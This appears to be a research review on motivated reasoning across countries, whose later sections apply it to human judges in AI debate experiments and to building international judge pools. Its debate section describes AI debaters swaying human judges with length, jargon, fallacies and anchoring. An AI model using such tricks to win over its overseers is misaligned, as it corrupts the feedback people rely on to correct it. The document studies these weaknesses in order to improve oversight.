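The two accounts differ on how people who disagree should judge the same evidence. If news is the whole explanation, they should judge it alike, except where their prior beliefs influence them. In the table experiments, everyone sees the same evidence and a gap remains, but prior beliefs could explain that gap, and years of different news can shape those beliefs.

In an experiment published in 2015, Kahan and another group of colleagues asked participants from the United States and England to judge the same study about climate change. Beforehand, some had read an article calling for tighter limits on emissions, and others had read one about geoengineering, the use of technology to counteract warming. Hierarchical individualists admire industry, and limits on emissions sound like an attack on it, while geoengineering sounds like work for engineers. People with opposing worldviews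 disagreed less about the study if they had read about geoengineering.

Because readers were randomly assigned to articles, differences in news habits or prior beliefs can't easily explain this result. It suggests that people judge evidence partly by what it seems to imply, and that this happens outside the United States too. But it doesn't show that they were protecting their standing in a group. Someone who dislikes regulation for her own reasons, and doesn't care what her friends think, might also look harder for faults in a study that seems to support more regulation.

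### What a weak divide can hide

The Queensland team studied 25 countries and suggested that where ideology didn't predict scepticism, people were more likely to be judging climate science on its merits. That optimistic conclusion may be true in some places, but a weak correlation can't establish it.

Sweden and Britain are the clearest examples of why weak political division over climate change is a poor guide to whether people read evidence without political bias. In the 25-country survey, the correlation between left–right position and climate scepticism was 0.10 in Sweden and 0.08 in Britain, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Yet the table experiments found clear accuracy gaps in both countries on questions about immigrants and Muslims. Immigration had become a sign of group membership there, but climate change had not to the extent that it had in the United States.

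A strong political divide doesn't guarantee an accuracy gap. Maguire and colleagues found none on COVID-19, although Americans were divided over it. Perhaps the two sides had learned different things about the virus but could still read a table equally well.

People can also agree without having weighed the evidence. Trust in climate scientists is unusually high in China, and Ghasemi and colleagues link this to public support for the government's climate policies. Chinese respondents may have good reasons for their trust, but survey results would look much the same if most of them were adopting the government's position.

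A survey can also miss a divide by measuring the wrong political identity. Left and right are convenient labels for an international survey, but in Britain after the Brexit referendum they would have been a poor guide to who was a Leaver. European Social Survey data show that left–right position is associated with climate attitudes in Western Europe even among people with similar views on economic equality and culture, so the label itself seems to matter there. The same analysis found no such link in Central and Eastern Europe, where the labels have a different history and the Queensland team's two political scales can even point in opposite directions.

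A scientific question's subject doesn't determine whether it becomes political. Chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators, posed much the same problem as carbon dioxide, in that scientists warned of damage to the atmosphere and the remedy was to regulate industry. The United States restricted their use in aerosols by 1978, and no popular movement of ozone sceptics formed to oppose this, perhaps because substitutes were on the way and companies had less to lose.

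*Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* traces American opinion from 1972 to 2022 and finds that the ideological divide widened suddenly in recent years, as trust fell among conservatives and rose among liberals. The left and right in a country may therefore agree about a scientific question in one survey and disagree about it by the next.

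## What is known outside wealthy Western democracies?

The climate surveys include countries such as India, China and Egypt, but experiments on how people there judge evidence against their own group are scarce. Most of the relevant experiments were done in India, and participants judged whether news stories were true instead of reading a table. Badrinathan (2021) notes in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* that little is known about how to counter misinformation outside the United States.

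Newer work doesn't necessarily add evidence from outside wealthy Western democracies. Liu (2026), in *Political identity, algorithmic news exposure, and trust in digital media*, found that people with stronger political identities reported more motivated reasoning, and that those who reported more of it were more susceptible to misinformation. But all 420 participants lived in Australia. They also answered every question in a single survey, so the results can't show what causes what.

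### An hour's lesson in Bihar

Political scientists have traditionally described Indian parties as loosely organised and not divided by ideology, and Indian elections as volatile. If identity-protective cognition requires American-style party loyalty, supporters of different Indian parties should judge political stories in much the same way.

Badrinathan's field experiment took place in May 2019, during a general election, in the city of Gaya in Bihar, the state with India's lowest literacy rate. Interviewers visited people at home and gave two thirds of them a lesson of up to an hour on checking stories, which covered how to find out where a photograph first appeared and how to use a fact-checking website. The interviewer then explained why four political stories were false. Half of this group heard about stories that favoured the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party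 of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and the other half about stories that hurt it. The remaining third of participants heard about plastic pollution.

About two weeks later, after voting ended but before the count, interviewers showed 1,224 of the participants fourteen stories and asked whether each was false. Twelve of the stories were false, and half of the fourteen favoured the BJP while the other half went against it.

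The lesson had no detectable effect on average, but BJP supporters and non-supporters responded in opposite ways to the six false stories that favoured the party. According to Badrinathan's (2020) working paper, released before the journal article, non-supporters spotted 0.277 more of these stories after the lesson (about 5 percentage points per story), while BJP supporters spotted 0.135 fewer (about 2 points per story). The pattern for stories that hurt the BJP was similar but smaller, and not statistically significant.

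Badrinathan regards this as motivated reasoning and cites Kahan's argument that people have a stake in their standing within their group. She thinks it appeared in a country with weak party ties because of loyalty to Modi himself. This fits the earlier idea that a prominent leader can turn factual claims into signs of loyalty.

This result is weaker support for identity-protective cognition than it may seem. Only one of the seven stories that favoured the BJP was true, so someone who called them all false would have been right about six. Opponents of the BJP could have improved by becoming more careful, or just by becoming readier to dismiss anything that made the party look good. Badrinathan acknowledges that they may have given the answer that suited their identity.

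The decline among BJP supporters is also hard to interpret. The main analysis combines both versions of the lesson, but one version debunked stories that hurt the BJP, which should have pleased its supporters. Strangers who arrive during an election to talk about false political stories may look like opponents, and when they return, loyal voters might defend the party in their answers even if they don't believe the stories. Without the lesson, BJP supporters were better than other people at spotting false stories. That could explain why the lesson didn't help them, but not why they got worse.

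Belief in ten of the twelve false stories followed party lines, but the gaps were small. The widest was about 9 percentage points, on a rumour about pollution in the Ganges. Badrinathan contrasts this with the false claim that Barack Obama was not born in the United States, on which Democrats and Republicans have differed by as much as 80 points. This compares one notorious American rumour with a dozen Indian ones, most of which few people believed, so it is weak evidence of which country is more partisan in general.

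### Corrections that worked

Corrections rarely make people's beliefs less accurate, and Badrinathan calls for more research on whether her result is robust. Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, cite simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in which fact-checks reduced belief in false claims.

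Badrinathan, Simon Chauchard and Niloufer Siddiqui later ran an experiment in the Pakistani province of Punjab and the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where rumours have led mobs to attack members of minorities. Political Science Now's *Rumor Has It* reports that correcting the rumours made people believe them less and lowered support for the violence. Support fell more in Pakistan than in India. Prior distrust of the other group did not weaken the effect, though one would expect it to if people reject any fact that helps the other side.

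In India, belief in at least one rumour that suited the ruling party's agenda did not change. Identity could explain this, but so could familiarity, since people may have heard that rumour many times. One rumour among several is weak evidence for a theory.

### The same headlines in sixteen countries

Arechar and colleagues ran the largest experiment outside the West, recruiting 34,286 social media users between February and April 2021. They recruited about 2,000 people in each of 16 countries: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Italy, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant saw ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. A quarter rated how accurate the headlines were, and the rest said how likely they were to share them, some after a prompt to think about accuracy or a few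 tips on spotting false news.

In every country, people rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones, and people who did better on the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, were better at telling the two apart. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the test was associated with a gap between ratings of true and false headlines that was about 3.4 percentage points larger. Believing that political opinions should rest on evidence more than on what one's party says had an association of the same size with this gap.

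Average belief in false headlines varied widely between countries, and Indians believed them more than twice as much as Britons did. Belief in true headlines varied little. People were better at telling the two apart in countries with more individualistic cultures and more open political systems. Analytic thinking was linked to good judgement everywhere, but the link was generally stronger in less collectivist and less corrupt countries.

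The misinformation researcher Andrew Guess, quoted by Schoenberger in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, thinks Arechar's study shows conclusively that the psychology behind belief in misinformation is similar around the world. That may be right for the traits the study measured, but it doesn't extend to identity-protective cognition. Arechar's team chose headlines that would make sense everywhere and avoided country-specific ones. This made the countries comparable but removed most of the claims that could have come to signal membership of a local group. The researchers also didn't sort the headlines by which side they favoured, so the experiment can't yield an accuracy gap.

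Judging a headline is also a different task from reading evidence against one's group. A headline contains almost no evidence, so readers rely on what they have already heard and on whether the claim sounds plausible. A Nigerian who believes a false claim about the virus may therefore have reasoned well from bad information. In the covariance task, the table contains all the evidence needed for the right answer, so a wrong answer shows that the reader misread it.

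The study's finding about crowds deserves similar caution. When Arechar and colleagues averaged just ten ratings per headline, a randomly chosen true headline scored higher than a randomly chosen false one more than 80% of the time in every country. Averaging improves accuracy when people err in different directions, but it can reduce accuracy when they share a bias. If each person has a 60% chance of being wrong because the false answer favors the majority's religion, a majority vote of fifteen such people is wrong about 79% of the time.

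The samples weren't representative either. Participants were more educated than the general population in some countries, and the researchers turned away more than a third of those who started the survey because they had no social media account or failed simple attention checks. The samples may therefore be missing the people most likely to misjudge the headlines.

### Religion, caste, ethnicity and nation

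Party may be the wrong way to group people in much of the world. Chauchard and Badrinathan (2025), in *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation*, argue that religion and ethnicity shape beliefs in many countries outside the West, and that in India religion may influence belief in falsehoods both through party and independently of it. Researchers in India already define closeness between people by religion. For example, Armand, Augsburg and colleagues (2023), in *Social Proximity and Misinformation*, ran a field experiment on health messages that centered on whether sender and receiver shared a religion, in two cities with tensions between Hindus and Muslims.

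Chauchard and Badrinathan surveyed 1,600 Indian adults, representative of the country's internet users. People who were more religious, or who felt colder towards the other religious group, believed more misinformation. Part of this association has little to do with group loyalty. Some of the false medical claims drew on traditional remedies, and a devout person may believe in a remedy because it belongs to her tradition, whatever her friends think of it. As with Leavers and the EU, belonging to the group partly means holding certain beliefs.

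The researchers then showed participants WhatsApp conversations in which someone made a false claim and, in some versions, another user corrected it. Some corrections quoted Hindu scripture on the importance of truth, and some of these appeared in a chat presented as a religious group. For conspiracy theories about the pandemic, adding scripture made a correction more effective and also reduced belief in other falsehoods that nobody had corrected. For medical claims, scripture alone had no effect. Scripture in a religious group chat did work, but not significantly better than an ordinary correction.

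These results suggest that people accept an unwelcome fact more easily when it doesn't threaten their group, as Kahan's theory predicts. But they also fit a simpler explanation, since people tend to trust those who share their values, and a trusted source is a good reason to change one's mind. One participant's account is closer to Kahan's idea that people go along with their group to avoid social penalties. This person forwarded doubtful messages to a Hindu group to avoid being the only member who didn't share them, and believed a message if many others liked it.

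*Preaching to the converted* tested party against religion more directly, in an experiment within a representative survey after an Indian election. Participants read misinformation of the kind an opposition party might use to divide voters over religion. It should have moved people across party lines if they processed it as members of a religion, but only the party's existing supporters if they processed it as partisans. The paper reports that the misinformation was only partly effective, and that some of the party's supporters moved towards its policy. This somewhat favours the partisan explanation, but the result concerns support for a policy as well as belief.

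There is much less evidence on caste, although it could plausibly matter as much. In Badrinathan's account of the 2019 campaign, the BJP told local volunteers to sort voters into WhatsApp groups by religion and caste so that each group could get its own messages. Rediff's *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025), an interview about a later experiment in Bihar schools, describes false stories passing through families, caste groups and local chats where trust is personal, and children learning not to question what an elder forwards. Castes could therefore hold different prior beliefs simply because they receive different news. To separate the effect of news from that of caste loyalty, an experimenter would have to give members of different castes the same figures on a dispute between them, such as the effects of reserving government jobs for lower castes.

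Arechar and colleagues found that members of ethnic minorities were, on average, somewhat worse at telling true headlines from false ones. This is a difference in overall accuracy, not an accuracy gap, which would require headlines that favoured one ethnic group over another.

Nationality is harder to study because it can unite a whole country. If nearly everybody shares the same national loyalty, comparing groups of citizens would show no gap even if all of them misread a table that embarrassed their country. Researchers would need participants from both sides of a border. They could, for instance, show Indians and Pakistanis the same table about a military dispute, with the headings reversed for half of the people in each country. In India, national identity may also overlap with religious identity. A 2021 Pew Research Center survey found that 81% of Hindus there thought being Hindu was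 important to being truly Indian.

### Tests that are too hard

Ability amplification is particularly difficult to test in poor countries, because a numeracy test can't distinguish between participants if most of them get nearly every question wrong. *Low numeracy is associated with poor financial well-being around the world* uses a poll in 141 countries to show that low numeracy is much more common in low-income countries. It also notes that almost all research on numeracy comes from rich countries in Europe and North America.

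Low numeracy could also hide the accuracy gap. Suppose that people who can work out percentages solve the covariance task 80% of the time when the correct answer suits their group and 50% of the time when it doesn't, while everyone else follows a shortcut and gets it wrong. If 60% of people in one country can work out percentages, the gap is 0.60 × 30 = 18 points. If only 15% can in another country, the gap is 4.5 points, although the people who can calculate are equally biased in both countries. A table with the percentages already printed would allow a fairer comparison.

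### When an honest answer is risky

The sixteen countries in Arechar's study include China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, where criticising the government can have serious consequences. The study asked people how much they valued democracy and whether political opinions should follow evidence or party. Some people in a one-party state may choose the answer that seems safest, so an answer there doesn't necessarily mean what it would in Italy.

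People who are afraid to criticize their government may tell researchers they support it, which puts them in the wrong group in an experiment on identity-protective cognition. If a quarter of the declared supporters are really critics, a true gap of 20 points between the two groups will be measured as 15. Sorting Britons by party hides part of the gap between Leavers and Remainers in the same way, because it mixes the two groups.

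A list experiment can estimate how many people are hiding their views. Researchers give half of the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I support the government". They ask each person only how many of the statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60% support the government. Nobody has to reveal an individual opinion, but this also means researchers can't use the answers to sort people into groups.

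Fear can also change people's answers to the table. A critic of the government may correctly read figures that show a policy failing and still say that it worked. If supporters also say that it worked, both groups give the same wrong answer, and a researcher who compares the groups on that table, as Kahan and colleagues did, will find no gap. A researcher who instead compares tables that favour the government with tables that don't will find much lower accuracy on the unfavourable tables and may mistake this for bias. Sorting people by religion or region and choosing a dispute that the authorities don't care about would reduce the problem, but the authorities often watch the disputes that matter most to people's groups.

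## Who judges AI debates, and do their existing beliefs sway them?

A judge of an AI debate has more evidence than someone reading a headline but less than someone reading a covariance table. She sees only what the two AI systems present, and each is arguing to win.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback. People rate answers, and the system learns to produce the kind they rate highly. Their ratings become unreliable when the answers are too hard for them to check. In a debate, two equally capable systems attack each other's arguments. The judge doesn't have to know the answer, as long as she can tell when one system has exposed a flaw in the other's case. The proposal rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

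Whether that premise holds depends on the judges. If they favour whichever answer suits their group, a system trained on their verdicts will learn to favour the same answers.

Researchers usually measure whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer. That answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always believes the AI scores 50%.

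Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the earlier results on debate as mixed. In the first experiments, judges answered questions about a text they hadn't fully read, and short debates didn't make them more accurate. Debate did better than consultancy in later experiments where the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Questions about a story are a sensible way to imitate an AI that knows more than its judge, but they give the judge no earlier opinion to defend. Researchers have only recently asked what happens when judges already have beliefs about the question.

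### Who the judges were

Four recent teams recruited their judges through Prolific, and only one limited recruitment to a single country. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 US residents proficient in English and picked 68 as judges. Carro and her colleagues accepted people whose first language was English. They recruited about 690 and kept 507 after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check.

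Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, analysed data from 369 people, who had to be fluent in English and have a perfect approval record on Prolific. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a simpler form of oversight than a full debate. The 192 people in their first experiment needed a good approval record and a desktop or laptop computer.

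| Study | Judges | Who could take part | What they judged | Nationality or politics in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 68, of whom 51 judged debates | US residents proficient in English | Claims about COVID-19 | Politics, as a control for consultancy only |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | People with English as a first language | Little-known science and technology | Neither |
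| Liu and colleagues | 369 | Fluent English speakers | Detective stories | Neither |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 | Prolific users with a good record and a computer | Law, medicine and an invented language | Neither |

A language requirement is a poor way to control for judges' country. Native English speakers live in Britain, the United States, Australia, Nigeria and many other places, and a pool of fluent speakers can also include Poles and Brazilians reading in their second language. An average over such a pool could hide large differences between countries, and a researcher who repeats the experiment may unknowingly get a different mix of nationalities.

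Liu and colleagues list background questions about age, education, professional roles, and experience with debates and detective puzzles. The answers might explain who is good at judging, but they don't identify anyone's political or national group.

### Debates about COVID-19

To get judges with strong and opposing beliefs, Rahman and colleagues selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges assessed factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how sure she was. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either before giving a final verdict. The debaters could cite misinformation as well as reliable sources,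 and the judge could not read the scientific articles behind the claims.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the AI's arguments.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about 7 points. The paper's abstract highlights a benefit of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. The figure is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

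Consultancy harmed mainstream judges because they were easier to talk out of a correct answer. When judges started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges gave in 60% of the time and sceptics 39%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident machine, though the experiment doesn't test this.

All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy, because the debate judges had more practice and may have paid closer attention. They knew little more than the full group, though, since their accuracy before hearing any arguments was almost the same. The 7-point gain is more reliable evidence than the 10-point advantage over consultancy because it compares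 the same judges on the same claims before and after a debate.

Rahman and colleagues also suggest that debate may make the two belief groups about equally accurate. After a debate, the odds of a correct verdict were 1.10 times as high for mainstream judges as for sceptics, with an uncertainty range of 0.71 to 1.71. If sceptics are right 69% of the time, mainstream judges could be from 8 percentage points less accurate to 10 points more accurate.

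Even if the two groups were equally accurate, both could still be biased. Suppose half of the claims have answers that suit sceptics and the other half have answers that suit mainstream judges. Each group is right 80% of the time when the answer suits it and 60% of the time when it doesn't. Both groups then score 70% overall, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal the 20-point gap within each group. To detect the gap, a researcher would have to sort the claims by which side the answers favour, and the published comparison doesn't do this.

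The scores before the debates suggest that many of the claims had little to do with what divided the judges. The correct answers came from scientific articles, so judges who trust mainstream science should have started well ahead on any claim that separates the two camps, but they led by 2 points before the debates and 4 before the consultancies. Some of the claims are about topics in which neither camp has an obvious stake, such as why bats tolerate viruses or whether men produce more antibodies than women.

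### Debates about things few people know

Carro and colleagues took the opposite approach and chose topics on which people were likely to have weak beliefs. The ten topics included supersonic aircraft, quantum computers, images of black holes, and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). The researchers asked each participant a general question, such as whether people had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and used the answer to sort participants by whether they started with a correct or false general belief. Each participant then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

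Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and answered the same question before and after it, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Consultancy did not improve accuracy. Of 80 people, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger increase than debate produced.

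The difference between 19 and 4 is good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but weaker evidence that they ended up as good judges. With 92 people, the final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it could be no better than chance. It was also only about 9 points above the final accuracy under consultancy, a difference with a margin of error of about 15 points.

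The judges' existing beliefs still mattered after the debate:

| General belief | Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

The debate narrowed the difference between the two groups from 42 points to 26, though with so few people, the remaining difference could be as small as 6. Someone who doubts that supersonic airliners ever flew has reason to doubt a debater who says the United States banned them in the 1970s, and a few hundred words from an AI needn't overcome that doubt. Some of the difference may also come from general knowledge, because people who know about supersonic aircraft probably know more about aviation policy.

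Another reason for caution is that Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no experts checked them. On bioprinting, they count as correct the claim that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A well-informed person might reasonably dispute that, and the researchers would then class her belief as false.

Carro and colleagues avoided divisive topics because, although people have stronger beliefs about politically polarised questions, such questions often lack an agreed answer, so nobody can score the judges. This is an obstacle for debates about whether a policy works in general. It is less of one for debates about what a covariance table shows, because the table has a correct answer even when its subject is handguns or refugees.

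### Does a panel of judges do better?

Carro and colleagues also tried several ways of combining judges. To test voting, they sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 panels of three, whose members had all read the same debate. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures rose to 45.8% and 65.3%. These were the highest accuracies of any method they tested.

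Most of that improvement comes from the debate rather than the voting. Across the three experiments that supplied the panels, about 59% of individual judges were right after reading a debate. If three such judges make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right with probability 3 × 0.59² − 2 × 0.59³, or about 63%. The panels scored almost exactly that, 4 points better than a single judge.

The benefit depended heavily on the panel members' initial beliefs. In half of the panels, at least two members started with the correct general belief, and 83.3% of those panels reached the right verdict after the debate. In the other half, at least two members started with the false belief, and only 41.7% of those panels reached the right verdict. Voting therefore doesn't correct for a belief that most of the panel shares.

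In two experiments, discussing a debate after reading it did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one, reading the debate raised the accuracy of 127 people from 52.0% to 63.0%. They then discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy afterward was 62.2%. In the other, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy was 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion, a change well within the range of chance. In both experiments, people finished more confident than they had been before the debate.

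These groups were strangers discussing subjects on which they had no reputation to defend, so their discussions may have been unusually harmless. On a divisive topic, a judge might learn during the discussion which answer her side favours, and the experiment can't show what she would do then.

### Style, speaking order and trust in the machine

Things other than beliefs can sway a judge, and a researcher who doesn't measure them could mistake some of them for group bias. Liu and colleagues tested four rhetorical tricks in debates about detective stories. They made one side's arguments longer, filled them with jargon, slipped in logical fallacies, or placed information early to anchor the judge's thinking. The side using the trick sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent person. Each participant judged one debate.

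The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 points, with an interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The researchers kept a manipulated version of a debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none of them the other way, so the debates were not a random sample of manipulative arguments. Ordinary bad rhetoric may therefore sway people less, although a system trained against human judges would also keep whatever works.

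The 88 judges who could say which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges found the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each. The truthful side spoke first in two of them, and those two may have been easier to solve.

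Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, because it is difficult to trigger through the text of an argument alone. The omission suits their design, since readers have no prior opinion about who took a diamond necklace. The 8.6 points therefore measure a weakness that judges may share whatever their politics or nationality. But if jargon impresses second-language readers more than native speakers, a pool of judges from several countries could show national differences unrelated to group loyalty.

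Recchia and colleagues studied confirmation bias, but they tested a belief that the experiment itself had created. They told participants that an AI model was usually but not always right, and let them question it about four difficult problems. The model's own answers, which the researchers had recorded beforehand, were right on three of the four. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

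People relied heavily on the model. On average, the probability they gave to its answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their final answers were correct 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always copying the model. Reading arguments for both sides made people more cautious. Their odds on the model's answer rose about threefold, compared with about fivefold for people who hadn't read the arguments. The arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis, they helped when the model was wrong, which are the cases that matter most for supervising an AI.

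In a second experiment, people did their own research online and became more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. A judge can therefore lean towards one side of a debate because she has guessed which answer is the AI's own. This tendency could also differ between countries if people in some trust AI more, and a researcher could easily mistake that difference for a political one.

### A prior belief is not a group

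Judges' existing beliefs sway them, but none of these studies shows that the judges were protecting a group. Rahman and colleagues come closest, because American opinion on COVID-19 divided along party lines. But they sorted judges by their beliefs about the virus, so a sceptic who rejects a true claim about vaccines may be protecting her standing among unvaccinated friends or weighing the claim against her prior belief. The American table experiments couldn't distinguish these explanations either, although they did sort people by party.

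Political stance could have helped to separate the two explanations. If identity matters, a conservative sceptic should resist a correction more than a liberal sceptic with equally firm beliefs. Rahman and colleagues asked judges whether they were conservative, liberal or moderate, and controlled for the answer when they analysed consultancy. When they analysed debate, they instead controlled for whether judges lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside, partly because a statistical selection procedure favoured that model. With 51 judges, such a procedure can easily drop a variable that matters. Controlling for politics also doesn't test whether politics made judges cling to their beliefs, because it estimates the effect of belief among people with the same politics.

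The result might not hold in another country, even among judges with the same beliefs. False beliefs about the virus were less closely tied to conservatism in Britain than in the United States, so 34 British sceptics recruited with the same questionnaire would probably be more politically mixed than the American group. They might change their minds more readily because the belief is less a mark of political identity in Britain.

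The debates that Carro's and Liu's teams studied in 2026 were on topics with almost no group meaning, such as the date of the first exascale computer or the theft of a briefcase. (Lab-grown embryo models, one of Carro's ten topics, might be an exception for some religious people.) Carro's two belief groups still differed by 26 points. If a future experiment finds that supporters of two parties differ by 26 points in their verdicts on a political claim, prior beliefs alone could therefore account for the difference.

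### Judges from other countries

AI models would be useful if they could stand in for judges from countries where recruiting is hard. Rahman and colleagues tried something similar within the United States. They gave GPT-4o each human judge's profile, including age, religion, politics and views on COVID-19, and had it judge the same claims. The simulated judges were more accurate than the people they imitated, with accuracy of up to 78.5% after a debate.

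However, they were poor imitations of the human judges. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 66.1% of the time with the profile and 67.9% without it. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases even if their errors were independent. The profiles did bring the model closer to the human judges after consultancy, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

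In experiments by Carro and colleagues, AI models also responded to debate differently from people. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, whereas people who actually held a false belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. A model told to play a stubborn person from Poland or Brazil may therefore be harder to persuade than the real person.

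Evidence about people in several countries has to come from research on persuasion. Lin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between AI systems and voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. These conversations are more like consultancy than debate, because the voter hears from one AI and no opponent. A preference for a candidate is also neither correct nor incorrect, so a larger shift in one country wouldn't show that its people are worse at recognising the truth or more loyal to their group. The voters were choosing between different candidates in each country, and people who know a candidate well are probably harder to persuade than people who are still deciding.

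## How should an international pool of debate judges be built and read?

If a developer recruits debate judges online from several countries and trains AI systems on their verdicts, how often those verdicts are right will depend partly on how many of the judges belong to groups that welcome the true answer. A simple model can only illustrate how large this effect could be, because debate experiments haven't yet measured the accuracy gap between these judges and the others.

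### How a lopsided pool changes the verdicts

Let *a* be the accuracy of a pool in which half of the judges find the truth congenial, *d* the accuracy gap, and *s* the share of the pool that finds the truth congenial. Judges who like the true answer are right with probability a + d/2, and judges who dislike it with probability a − d/2. Averaging over the pool gives

accuracy = s(a + d/2) + (1 − s)(a − d/2) = a + d(s − ½)

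With a = 0.65 (between the accuracies in Rahman's and Carro's debates) and d = 0.20 (about the gap in the larger Swedish and British table experiments), a judge picked at random is right 71% of the time if 80% of the pool finds the truth congenial, and 59% of the time if only 20% does. Voting widens the difference. If judges err independently, a majority vote of five is right 85% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second.

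An average over all topics hides this. If the truth suits the pool's majority on half of the claims and its minority on the other half, single judges average 65% and panels of five about 76%, the same as a perfectly balanced pool. Only separate results for the two kinds of claim would show the difference.

Checking whether judges tend to make the same mistakes wouldn't help much either. Across all the claims in this example, the correlation between two judges' errors is only 0.016, which most researchers would treat as independence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar danger in handing safety research to AI systems, where people who wrongly treat research results as independent become overconfident that a system is safe.

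With a base accuracy of 65% and a 20-point gap, judges are right more than half the time even if all of them dislike the truth. On harder questions they may not be. Carro and colleagues' single judges were 57.6% accurate after a debate. With that as the base and the same gap, the pool's average accuracy falls below 50% once fewer than 12% of the judges find the truth congenial. The table below uses a base of 55% and a gap of 30 points, which is close to the difference between people at the two ends of Lind's Swedish scale.

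| Share of the pool that finds the truth congenial | One judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 75% | over 99% |
| 20% | 46% | 43% | 21% |
| Average of these two rows | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% | 84% |

Adding judges from the same pool raises average accuracy slightly, but verdicts on claims that most of the pool dislikes get steadily worse. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell point out that majority votes can strengthen weakly good judgement but also make weakly bad judgement worse. They suspect that debate works the same way, helping judges above some threshold of ability and misleading those below it, and that the threshold may vary from question to question. In the model, the threshold also varies with the pool,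 so the same people could be good enough to judge one claim but do harm by judging another.

### How many judges does it take to compare two countries?

To test whether the accuracy gap between congenial and uncongenial claims is wider in one country than in another, a study needs four groups of people, one for each type of claim in each country. If each person gives one verdict and about half of all verdicts are right, the variance of the measured accuracy in a group of n people is 0.25/n. The difference between the two countries' gaps combines four such measurements, so its variance is 1/n and its standard error is 1/√n.

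For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). The standard error here is 1/√n, where n is the number of people in each of the four groups. If the gaps differ by 10 points, 0.10 = 2.8/√n, so n is 784. The study needs 3,136 people in total, four times as many as it would take to detect a 10-point gap within a single country.

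No debate experiment has come near this size. Even if Liu and colleagues had drawn their 369 judges evenly from two countries, with the truth congenial to half of them, they could have reliably detected a difference between the countries' gaps only if it was about 29 points or more. For all 507 of Carro's judges, who worked under five different protocols, the minimum is 25 points. Either study could easily have missed the difference between a country with a 20-point gap and one with none.

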